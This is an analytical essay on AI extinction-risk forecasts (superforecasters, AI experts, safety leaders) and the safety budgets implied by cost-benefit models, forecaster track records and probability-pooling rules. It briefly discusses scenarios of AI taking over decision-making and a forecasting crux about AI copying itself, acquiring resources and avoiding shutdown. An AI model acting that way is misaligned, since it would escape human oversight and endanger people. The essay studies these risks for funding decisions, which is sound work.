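| Source | Risk in the next ten years | Budget as the draft has it, % of GDP a year | Budget with matching units |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | 5.3 | 0 |
| XPT AI experts | 3% | 27.4 | 2.7 |
| Machine-learning researchers | 5% | 32.6 | 8.3 |
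| Safety leaders | 25% | 48.2 | 25.5 |

Timing affects the budget about as much as the choice of source. In the draft's version, moving all of the superforecasters' risk into one decade gives a budget of 5.3% of GDP, and keeping the even spread but switching to the AI experts' forecast gives 5.6%. With matching units, someone who accepts the machine-learning researchers' 5% risk and expects all of it soon should spend more than someone who accepts the safety leaders' 25% and spreads it over the century.

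Neither assumption suits every group. On the superforecasters' own dates, the extinction risk from 2027 to 2036 is 0.009%, so the first dollar spent on safety would return less than half a cent. The safety leaders expect AGI much sooner. If half of their 25% risk falls in the next ten years, the corrected budget is 18.2% of GDP, or 10.7% if only half of that risk is extinction.

### Why the budgets bunch at the top and vanish at the bottom

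The safety leaders' 25% is five times the machine-learning researchers' 5%, but in the draft's version of the second table their budget is only about one and a half times as large. Spending an extra 10% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to one year's GDP, which by assumption halves the mitigable risk. So if the baseline risk doubles, that extra spending brings the mitigable risk back to where it would have been without the doubling. The best budget rises by less than 10 percentage points, however high the risk already is, because each further dollar is harder to give up when people have already given up a lot of consumption.

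At the lowest forecasts, the implied budget is zero because the first dollar spent would return less than a dollar. With matching units, lowering the baseline risk from 3% to 2% cuts the budget from more than $800 billion a year to zero. Few people could say with confidence which of those two risk levels they believe.

Both effects come from the assumed risk curve. Some spending is always worthwhile on the alternative curve, where the mitigable risk shrinks with the square root of spending. With matching units and an even spread, the best budgets on that curve are about $0.3 billion a year for the superforecasters' forecast, $19 billion for the AI experts', $31 billion for the machine-learning researchers' and $860 billion for the safety leaders'.

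The highest decade risk in the first table is 78 times the lowest, but the highest budget is more than 2,600 times the lowest. The budgets differ more because, on this curve, each extra dollar of early spending removes an amount of risk roughly proportional to the baseline risk divided by the square root of the amount already spent. If the risk is ten times as high, spending has to be about a hundred times as high before the last dollar's return falls to one dollar.

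A low forecast implies no public programme on Jones's curve and a small one on the square-root curve, so the clustered figures in the second table are not reassuring.

### A second model, with much larger sums

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include the superforecasters' 0.38% in their list of scenarios, which makes their model a natural check on these results. In the version of April 2026, they break a forecast into four steps. For the superforecasters, they suppose a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 10% chance that it then takes over decision-making from humans, and a 10% chance that its goals conflict with human ones from the start. If the goals are right at first, there is a further 10% chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Together these give

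20% × 10% × (10% + 90% × 10%) = 0.38%

The economists chose the four inputs as illustrations and warn readers not to attribute them to the forecasters. Many other combinations would also give 0.38%.

The paper then calculates how much consumption a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary decision-maker acting for all humanity, would give up to remove the danger. In the superforecasters' scenario, the planner would give up 93.9% of consumption every year, forever, assuming a discount rate of 3% and an economy that grows 30% a year after an AI takeover.

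That is the value of avoiding a 19% risk, not a 0.38% one, because the calculation starts at the moment of takeover, when the first two steps have already happened. Similarly, in the lowest scenario, which Growiec and Prettner match to the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, the planner faces a risk of about 2%. That planner would give up 25% of consumption a year on the same assumptions, and at least 12% on all the assumptions they try. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even LeCun's estimate justifies spending at least 10% of consumption a year. Their numbers support this for someone who knows that AI is about to take over, but not for someone who thinks a takeover will probably never happen.

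Their formula can also handle 0.38% directly. For a one-off risk p of immediate extinction, on the assumptions above, the planner would give up a share of consumption equal to

1 − e^(−20.8 × p)

At a 0.38% risk, the planner would pay up to 7.6% of consumption a year. With Jones's inputs, removing the same risk is worth 0.46 years of consumption, or 4.6% a year for only ten years. The planner would pay more because a good outcome brings enormous growth and because all future years count, including those of people not yet born. Both figures are the most that anyone should pay to remove the entire risk, not budgets, and *The Economics of p(doom)* has no curve that relates spending to safety.

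#### How much risk the planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner also calculate the largest risk the planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth. In their preferred case it is 0.28% (one passage of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%). This is again a risk at the moment of takeover, so it should be compared with the 10% chance of immediate disaster in the superforecasters' scenario, not with the superforecasters' 0.38%. The superforecasters never estimated the chance of immediate disaster. Their closest forecast was the 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070.

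The highest risk the planner would accept depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call *relative risk aversion*. With the same growth and discount rate, the planner would accept a 45% risk if relative risk aversion is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2, as in Jones's spending model. This range is far wider than the disagreement among forecasters. In an earlier model of the same choice, with growth of 10% a year, Jones found a limit of 33% with risk aversion of 1 and 2% or less with risk aversion of 2 or 3. If the AI also halved death rates from disease, the limit was about 25% even with risk aversion of 3, because people then have years of life to gain as well as to lose.

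The 0.28% is also doubtful because the model behind it places a very high value on life. The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive. The paper does not state today's multiple, but its published results can be reproduced only with a multiple of about 47,000, which implies that an average American could survive on little more than a dollar a year. At that multiple and a risk aversion of 1.5, one more year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, while valuing the life of a person with 40 years left at $10 million implies about 4.5 years.

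If we set the multiple so that a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 20%. Willingness to pay is much less sensitive, because the paper calculates it only for a risk aversion of 1. For a risk of 0.38%, it falls from 7.6% to 5.4% of consumption. So the model supports paying a high price to remove even a small risk, but it doesn't justify treating 0.28% as a limit on what society should tolerate.

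### What the next billion dollars has to achieve

Most funders decide only whether to pay for one more programme and never set a national budget. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so each percentage-point reduction in extinction risk is worth $34 trillion. A $1 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.00003 percentage points, or about 1 in 3.4 million.

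That threshold does not depend on the baseline risk. The forecast still matters, because a programme is more likely to remove some fraction of the risk than a fixed number of percentage points. If the risk is 0.38%, the $1 billion has to remove 0.008% of it to break even. The required share falls to 0.001% if the risk is 3%, 0.0006% if it is 5%, and 0.0001% if it is 25%.

A good programme may easily reach all of these levels. But the superforecasters' break-even effectiveness rises from 0.008% to 0.06% if we count only the next decade's share of their risk, assuming the risk is spread evenly over time.

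#### What donors spend now

Spending on AI safety has grown so fast that even year-old figures are out of date. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor in the field. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, on current plans, more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical research, security and bringing more people into the field ("fieldbuilding").

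The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven grantmakers, and its estimates add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, up from roughly $550 million for 2025. Some entries are guesses. The compiler estimated the figure for the adviser Longview Philanthropy by doubling the amount for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's entry is $250 million, although the foundation's priorities include AI's effects on young people, and Fortune (2026) reported its pledge of $1 billion over a year as a total for all its philanthropy. A few grants appear twice, once for the original donor and once for the organisation that passes the money on.

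The $1.8 billion excludes what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams, so total spending is higher. The donors' total is about 0.6% of American private investment in AI, which was $285.9 billion in 2025 according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Jones's minimum of 1% of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year, would exceed that investment.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's range of 1% to 8% of GDP to argue that the field is underfunded by a factor of more than 1,000 (three orders of magnitude, or OOMs). But 1% of GDP is about 170 times the donors' total for 2026. The argument also has the same problem with units as Jones's range.

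Gilson quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". On the square-root curve, Jones's claim holds for three of the four forecasts. The AI experts' forecast implies a budget about ten times what donors now give, and the safety leaders' implies nearly 500 times. Under the superforecasters' forecast, present spending is already more than enough, because the implied budget is only about a sixth of what donors now give.

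#### Where the choice of forecaster changes the decision

The next table requires no assumption about the curve. It shows the share of the coming decade's risk that a programme must remove to break even, with each forecast's risk spread evenly over its period. The $18 billion row represents ten years of donations at the 2026 rate, and the last row represents Jones's 1% of GDP a year for ten years.

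| Cost over ten years | XPT superforecasters | XPT AI experts | Machine-learning researchers | Safety leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.06% | 0.008% | 0.006% | 0.0008% |
| $18 billion | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.10% | 0.014% |
| $100 billion | 6% | 0.75% | 0.57% | 0.08% |
| $1 trillion | 60% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| $3.1 trillion | impossible | 23% | 18% | 2.4% |

On the superforecasters' estimates, the largest programme would not be worth its cost even if it removed all of the decade's risk. The $1 trillion programme would have to remove 60% of the risk to be worthwhile, and Jones thinks no amount of money could remove more than half. A $1 billion programme would be a good investment on every group's estimates if it removed a thousandth of the risk.

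No one has measured what safety spending achieves, so the table can only be compared with assumptions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. These relative cuts of 44% and 32% are large enough to justify everything in the table except the two largest programmes on the superforecasters' forecast. But Gan measures the services customers lose rather than dollars spent, and the size of the cut depends on how well safety research is assumed to work. The model also describes a company redirecting its own computers, which achieves something quite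 different from a grant to a university laboratory.

Suppose a programme would remove only 1% of the decade's risk. That reduction would be worth about $17 billion to Americans on the superforecasters' forecast, $130 billion on the AI experts', $170 billion on the machine-learning researchers' and $1.3 trillion on the safety leaders'. A funder can approve the programme if it costs less than $17 billion, or reject it if it costs more than $1.3 trillion, without deciding which forecast to believe. Between those limits, the decision depends on the forecast. For a programme that removes 10% of the risk, both limits are ten times as high.

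The lower limit is less certain than the upper one. If the risk follows the superforecasters' own dates instead of being spread evenly over time, the 1% cut is worth only about $3 billion, or $10 billion if it also prevents disasters that most people survive. At the price per life that Chevalier inferred from spending on asteroid defence, all these values would be about a thirteenth as large. Counting people in other countries, who would also be protected, would raise the values, but an American agency following its usual rules would leave them out.

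## Which forecasters have earned more trust

When a programme's cost falls between the lower and upper limits, the funder has to decide which forecasters to believe. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to use it, but many of the people who made such forecasts also answered questions that have since resolved, and a few of them spent two months arguing with people who disagreed.

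Superforecasters have a public record of accuracy, and few have careers that depend on AI being dangerous or safe. A conflict between people and an AI would also involve governments, armies and regulators, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of those. AI experts can reply that superforecasters usually start by asking how often similar things have happened, and advanced AI has no precedent. Safety researchers know the arguments for danger best, but many chose the field because those arguments had already convinced them.

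The superforecasters' record covers short periods. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, note that the average question in one of their online competitions stayed open for 214 days. They also mention a study in which experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on some kinds of question, though much less accurately than over two years. So some long-range skill may exist, but they know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over the many decades to 2100.

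### The score so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Four of the questions were about AI's results on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI achieved.

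| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters were further off every time. Their median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, while the experts' was 2030.

The ratio between the two columns measures how strongly each result favours the experts. Experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the Olympiad gold 3.7 times. Because rapid progress in language models drove all four results, they aren't independent, and multiplying their ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 would overstate the case for the experts. Treated as a single test, the results give odds of a little under 3 to 1, the typical ratio for one question. Someone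 who began with equal trust in the two groups should then give experts about three-quarters of the weight on the pace of AI.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on two measures of climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts also expected faster change than superforecasters on AI, but there the experts were more accurate. A general tendency to expect fast technological change could explain both results, so the experts' greater accuracy on AI may owe less to their knowledge of AI than it seems.

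Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

The mechanical rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. This seriously limits what a funder can learn about extinction from any such score, because a person who puts every disaster at zero will score very well until one occurs. To get 20 to 1 evidence for the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3%, a funder would need about 112 separate dangers, each with the same disputed probability, to all pass without a disaster. Surviving to 2030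 won't help settle the disagreement either, because both groups put extinction from AI by then at 0.02% or less.

The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. A funder therefore can't settle the dispute by adopting the extinction forecasts of the best short-range forecasters.

If a forecaster has underrated AI progress, that gives us much more reason to doubt their view of when the danger will come than their view of whether advanced AI would kill people once it existed. The two questions are partly linked, since a forecaster who underrates AI's abilities may also underrate the harm it can do, and fast progress leaves less time to prepare. But superforecasters who assumed transformative AI by 2070 still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%.

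#### Newer results

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated the scores at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters still underestimated them. This is a better argument for trusting the researchers than a single set of forecasting scores, because it shows that they corrected an error the superforecasters repeated.

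Superforecasters have since corrected it too, and by the spring of 2026 they expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

A group made up mostly of people who worry a great deal about AI forecast its 2025 score on a mathematics test almost exactly, but underestimated its score on a cybersecurity test and the revenue of AI companies. Epoch AI analysed forecasts from 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. They expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. On the cybersecurity test they expected 62%, and AI reached 82%. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion.

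That is a good record on technical progress, but the survey's respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, while the XPT's participants were forecasting nearly three years ahead, before ChatGPT's release. No group of superforecasters answered the same questions, so the results can't show whether they would have been more accurate than the respondents. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

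One survey question, more directly about danger than the others, asked whether OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Epoch AI points to another study in which superforecasters and biology experts also greatly underestimated how much AI would help people with biology. Helping someone make a weapon is far from causing extinction, but it is one of the few subjects on which forecasters have made testable predictions about harm, and those predictions were too low.

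### Paying people to predict one another

The XPT's organisers couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so they used *reciprocal scoring*. On each question with a date after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest got the best scores. The reasoning is that if the others are trying to be accurate, the best way to guess their answer is to work out where the evidence points, so participants who want the money have a reason to think hard about the question.

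Participants who did well at this gave much lower estimates of the risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. Among experts, the top fifth gave 0.24%, compared with 3%. The top experts gave 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts.

If the top experts and top superforecasters were the right people to trust, most of the disagreement would disappear. The experts' extinction forecast would be less than three times the superforecasters', instead of nearly eight times. Assuming the risk is spread evenly to 2100, a programme that removed 1% of the coming decade's risk would be worth about $10 billion to Americans on the top experts' forecast and $4 billion on the top superforecasters'. On the full groups' forecasts, it would be worth $130 billion and $17 billion.

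Superforecasters' higher scores may not justify trusting them more about AI. They outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they could know what their colleagues would say about AI without knowing more about AI than experts do.

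People also tend to assume that others think as they do. An expert who privately believed 0.24% would have guessed the superforecasters' median of 0.38% fairly well with no special skill, while one who believed 10% would probably have guessed too high. This could explain the top experts' low estimates. It is a weaker explanation for the top superforecasters' estimate of 0.088%, which was below the median of both groups. The samples are also small, since a fifth of the 29 AI experts is about six people.

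There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions. This isn't a good reason to prefer their lower estimates, because in the XPT accuracy on short-range questions didn't go together with low estimates. The lower estimates are worth trying in the budget calculation to see how much the result changes, but they shouldn't replace the medians of the full groups.

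### How the question is put

The experiment on answer formats is also a reason to doubt small numbers from more skilled people. When college graduates were asked simply for a percentage, their median estimate for extinction from AI was 5%. When they were shown the odds of other rare events and asked to answer in a "1 in X" format, the median was 1 in 15 million.

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 5% risk of death is worth $500,000 per person, while removing a 1-in-15-million risk is worth 67 cents. Neither risk estimate is a sound basis for a budget, since the respondents evidently had no settled opinion.

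The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which had the larger effect. People who see the chance of dying by lightning just before answering have a very low number in mind, which can pull their estimates down. Asking for a percentage can push estimates up, because people may think of 1% as about the smallest sensible answer.

Superforecasters differ from the general public, and those in the XPT could clearly use very small percentages, since their median forecast for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%. But being able to give such small numbers doesn't make their forecasts reliable. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thinks the XPT's figures could be too high or too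 low.

Experienced forecasters who give low probabilities also differ widely when answering the same question. At the end of the 2023 project in which sceptics and worried experts argued about AI, the 11 sceptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000. The 11 worried participants' estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%, a factor of 23. The sceptics were closer together in percentage points, but the factor matters more because a cost-benefit calculation multiplies by the probability.

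### Two months of argument

After the XPT, critics said that superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk and that too few of the experts could explain them. The institute set up the 2023 project partly to test these criticisms. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Staff at the funder Open Philanthropy or others in the effective altruism movement had recommended most of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read an introduction to the case for AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view.

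The question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The project defined this as extinction or a permanent collapse, in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Unlike the surveys, this definition excludes futures in which a large population lives on under an AI's control.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4.

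Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. But some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can list an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. Karger says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have brought agreement.

#### Where the two sides part

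Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, which the median concerned participant expected by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450.

Sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. The last few per cent of tasks may be the hardest to automate, as with self-driving cars, and an AI that thinks well may still lack the robots it needs to control anything physical. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

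| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 1% | 32% |
| Any of a wider set of very bad outcomes | 7.6% | 35% |

The wider set of outcomes in the last row adds the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The groups differ by a factor of less than five on this set, compared with a factor of 600 on an AI that intentionally wipes out humanity. The chance of a few survivors in remote places can't explain the disagreement, because the groups still differ by a factor of 32 in the fourth row, where 40% of humanity could live.

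Sceptics think misuse by people is the most likely of the three routes to extinction, while the concerned group thinks it is the least likely. The two groups' forecasts therefore differ by a factor of about 17 for a funder of safeguards against misuse, and by much more for a funder of research on AI systems' own goals. The choice of forecaster matters less for some programmes than the headline figures suggest.

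The two sides nearly agree about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that something in the wider set will happen, and the sceptics gave 30%. This near-agreement matters a good deal for a budget that includes future generations, but hardly at all for Jones's main calculation, since a disaster in 2300 would kill nobody alive today.

#### Questions that might settle it

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world.

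One pair of participants shows how little even this would settle. The sceptic began at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If testers find the dangerous abilities, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, which widens the gap to 30.3 points. If testers don't find them by 2030, the concerned participant would come down to 19.4%, and the gap would be 19.2 points. Averaging the pair's own forecasts gives a 22.2% chance of a positive finding, so the gap they should expect is

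22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Answering the best available question would close about one point of the 22.7-point gap, mainly if nothing happens and the worried become less worried. The typical sceptic would react more strongly to a positive finding, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

Each side would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. The most informative event for sceptics would be superforecasters' median estimate reaching 5%. The concerned group would learn most if well-known safety researchers halved their estimates, which wouldn't affect the typical sceptic at all.

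Impressive technical results might not settle the dispute either. One of the project's questions was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. A panel of experts would judge whether the key ideas came from AI.

Sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%. The group with the lower risk estimates therefore expected more of AI, the reverse of the XPT results. Neither group thought it would change the risk much. The typical sceptic said their estimate would stay at 0.12%, and the typical concerned participant said theirs would stay at 20%. Those were ten-minute forecasts, and people may react differently to the real event. Still, if the solution of a famous problem would leave both groups' estimates unchanged, higher test scores are unlikely to bring those estimates closer together.

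#### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

The remaining disagreement was about how to reason. Sceptics thought that a long series of things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while the concerned group thought that a long series of things would have to go right for it to survive. Each side multiplied the probabilities in its own series and got a low probability for the outcome the other side expected.

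Readers of Rosenberg and colleagues' summary had the same dispute. One argued that worried people need arguments with many steps because they predict a break with the past, while a sceptic can just point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably weak. The second reader has a point, but its strength depends on whether those records carry over to forecasts of AI catastrophe. The same habit of doubting predicted breaks with the past may have led superforecasters to expect slower AI progress in their 2022 forecasts than actually occurred.

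Some sceptics did not find their own low estimates reassuring. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. That is reasonable for a cheap programme, but whether a programme that costs $1 trillion is worth having could depend on which estimate is right.

### How far to move the weights

If a funder starts out trusting superforecasters and AI experts equally, the resolved questions justify giving experts about three times as much weight on forecasts of AI progress made in 2022. They justify a much smaller gap for forecasts made in 2026, because superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. The cleanest way to use this result is to update the superforecasters' AGI dates, which raises their extinction forecast from 0.38% to roughly 0.65%. Also cutting their weight on extinction would count the same mistake twice.

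The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens once AGI exists, which no resolved question tests. The underestimates of AI's help with biology weakly favour the higher figure and the reciprocal scores weakly favour the lower one, so a funder who stays near equal weights isn't ignoring any strong evidence.

The answer-format experiment is a reason to distrust fine distinctions between tiny probabilities, though it doesn't favour either group. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.009% risk for the coming decade could be several times too high or too low. If tripling that figure would change a decision, the funder should treat the forecast only as evidence that the risk is small.

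The sceptics and the concerned group argued for two months, so a funder can't dismiss the sceptics for never having heard the case for danger, or the concerned group for never having met a capable critic. But the funder shouldn't give the medians of 0.12% and 20% separate weight as the opinions of two typical groups, because the organisers chose people whose views were far apart. The same caution applies to the safety leaders' 25%. Their estimate belongs in the calculation because they know the arguments and similarly worried people have a good record on AI progress, but neither fact shows that they are better than anyone else at judging whether advanced AI would kill people.

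## Combining estimates that disagree

A funder who trusts superforecasters and safety leaders about equally needs to combine their estimates, 0.38% and 25%, into one. The common methods give probabilities that differ by a factor of nearly four, and the resulting budgets differ by even more.

### The median, the linear pool and the geometric pool

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) introduces the problem using the example of a hurricane threatening Miami. The chance of landfall there is 10%, 25% or 70%, depending on the forecasting model, and the governor of Florida wants one figure before deciding whether to evacuate.

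The *median* is the middle forecast, 25%. The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities, which is 35% with equal weights. The *geometric pool* is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Forecasts of 10%, 25% and 70% become odds of 1/9, 1/3 and 7/3. The cube root of their product is 0.44, which converts to a probability of 31%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back.

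The main argument for the median is that one extreme forecast can't move it far. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that, for this reason, the median was generally more accurate than the mean on sets of thirty tournament forecasts. The choice matters less when forecasts are close together. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which pools ten AI forecasts, the mean had an error score of 0.1140 and the median 0.1138, while a single forecast scored 0.1182.

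The linear pool keeps probabilities consistent with each other. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The linear pool assigns each event one-third, as it should, but the geometric pool assigns each 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. Scaling the three figures to total 100% would make an event's probability depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

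People who prefer the geometric pool care more about differences between very small probabilities. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 1 in 1,000. If the second expert lowers their estimate to 1 in 10,000, the linear pool stays at about 5%, while the geometric pool falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. If the expert had a good reason for the change, the linear pool barely reflects it.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right formula for combining estimates depends on where they came from. Averaging probabilities is correct when one of several alternative accounts applies and nobody knows which. The geometric pool is correct when the forecasters are repeating the same evidence.

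If two groups have independent evidence and started from the same probability, the right way to combine their forecasts is to multiply their odds and divide by the starting odds. For forecasts of 0.38% and 25%, this gives 0.13% if both groups started from 50%, and 11% if they started from 1%. Nobody knows the starting point, and the two groups have read many of the same arguments, so this method is of little use here.

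### Why the budget depends on the mean

The remaining disagreement between superforecasters and safety leaders looks most like a choice between rival accounts. Either advanced AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, or there is a substantial chance that it will. Suppose a funder gives each account a weight of one half, and a programme would remove a fraction r of the risk under either. The expected cut in risk is

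½ × r × 0.38% + ½ × r × 25% = r × 12.69%

The 12.69% figure is the linear pool. If the value of a life is fixed, the expected benefit is proportional to this figure, and the calculation uses no other average. The same is true in Jones's model, because expected utility falls linearly as the probability of extinction rises.

About 98.5% of the expected benefit comes from the possibility that the safety leaders are right. A median can discard such a possibility, but only when there are at least three forecasts. With two forecasts, the median equals the linear pool, because *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows the usual convention of averaging the two middle values when the number of forecasts is even.

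The next table pools all four headline medians (0.38%, 3%, 5% and 25%) with equal weights. It applies Jones's rule with matching units and assumes all the risk falls within ten years. Because the four groups answered different questions, the table is meant for comparing pooling rules, not for setting a budget.

| Rule | Pooled risk | Budget, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 8.3% | 13.9 |
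| Median | 4.0% | 5.8 |
| Geometric pool | 3.7% | 4.8 |

If the safety leaders had said 90% instead of 25%, the median would still be 4%.

Each of the four pooled inputs is a median, so it doesn't reflect how high the highest answers were. Using the mean for the machine-learning researchers (16.2%) and the safety leaders (34%), while keeping the medians for the two tournament groups, raises the linear pool from 8.3% to 13.4%.

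### The case against the mean

A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* offered a lottery as a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a very good investment. The median is 1 in 100 million, and the geometric pool is about 1 in 20 million. Anyone who thinks the safety leaders are simply wrong will have the same objection to the 12.69%.

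The geometric pool is instead vulnerable to very low forecasts. Under the convention in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, one forecast of zero makes the pool zero, unless someone else is certain that the event will happen. Seven of the experts and superforecasters in the XPT put extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and any one of those forecasts could reduce a budget based on the geometric pool to zero.

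Odds-averaging has also been slightly more accurate than the median or the mean on resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On about 850 questions, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. On the most recent 330 questions in a later check, the figures were 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094, respectively.

The Metaculus test is evidence about pooling forecasts on ordinary questions, but it doesn't carry over easily to extinction. It used probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it included nothing as low as 0.38%. It also scored the pooled probabilities by how close they came to the outcomes, so an error on a trivial question counted as much as an error on a grave one. But a funder who ignores a real 25% risk of extinction loses much more than one who prepares for a risk that turns out to be 0.38%.

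A related criticism of linear pools is that they stay too close to 50% on average, as shown by work cited in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017). The usual remedy is *extremizing*, which pushes the pooled figure towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one common way of pooling, that a small push is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters have different amounts of information.

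Extremizing moves a combined forecast further from 50%, so it would lower the estimate for extinction. It makes sense when each forecaster holds only part of the evidence, because together they should be more confident than any one of them. That reasoning doesn't apply to sceptics and worried experts who spent two months exchanging arguments and still interpreted them differently.

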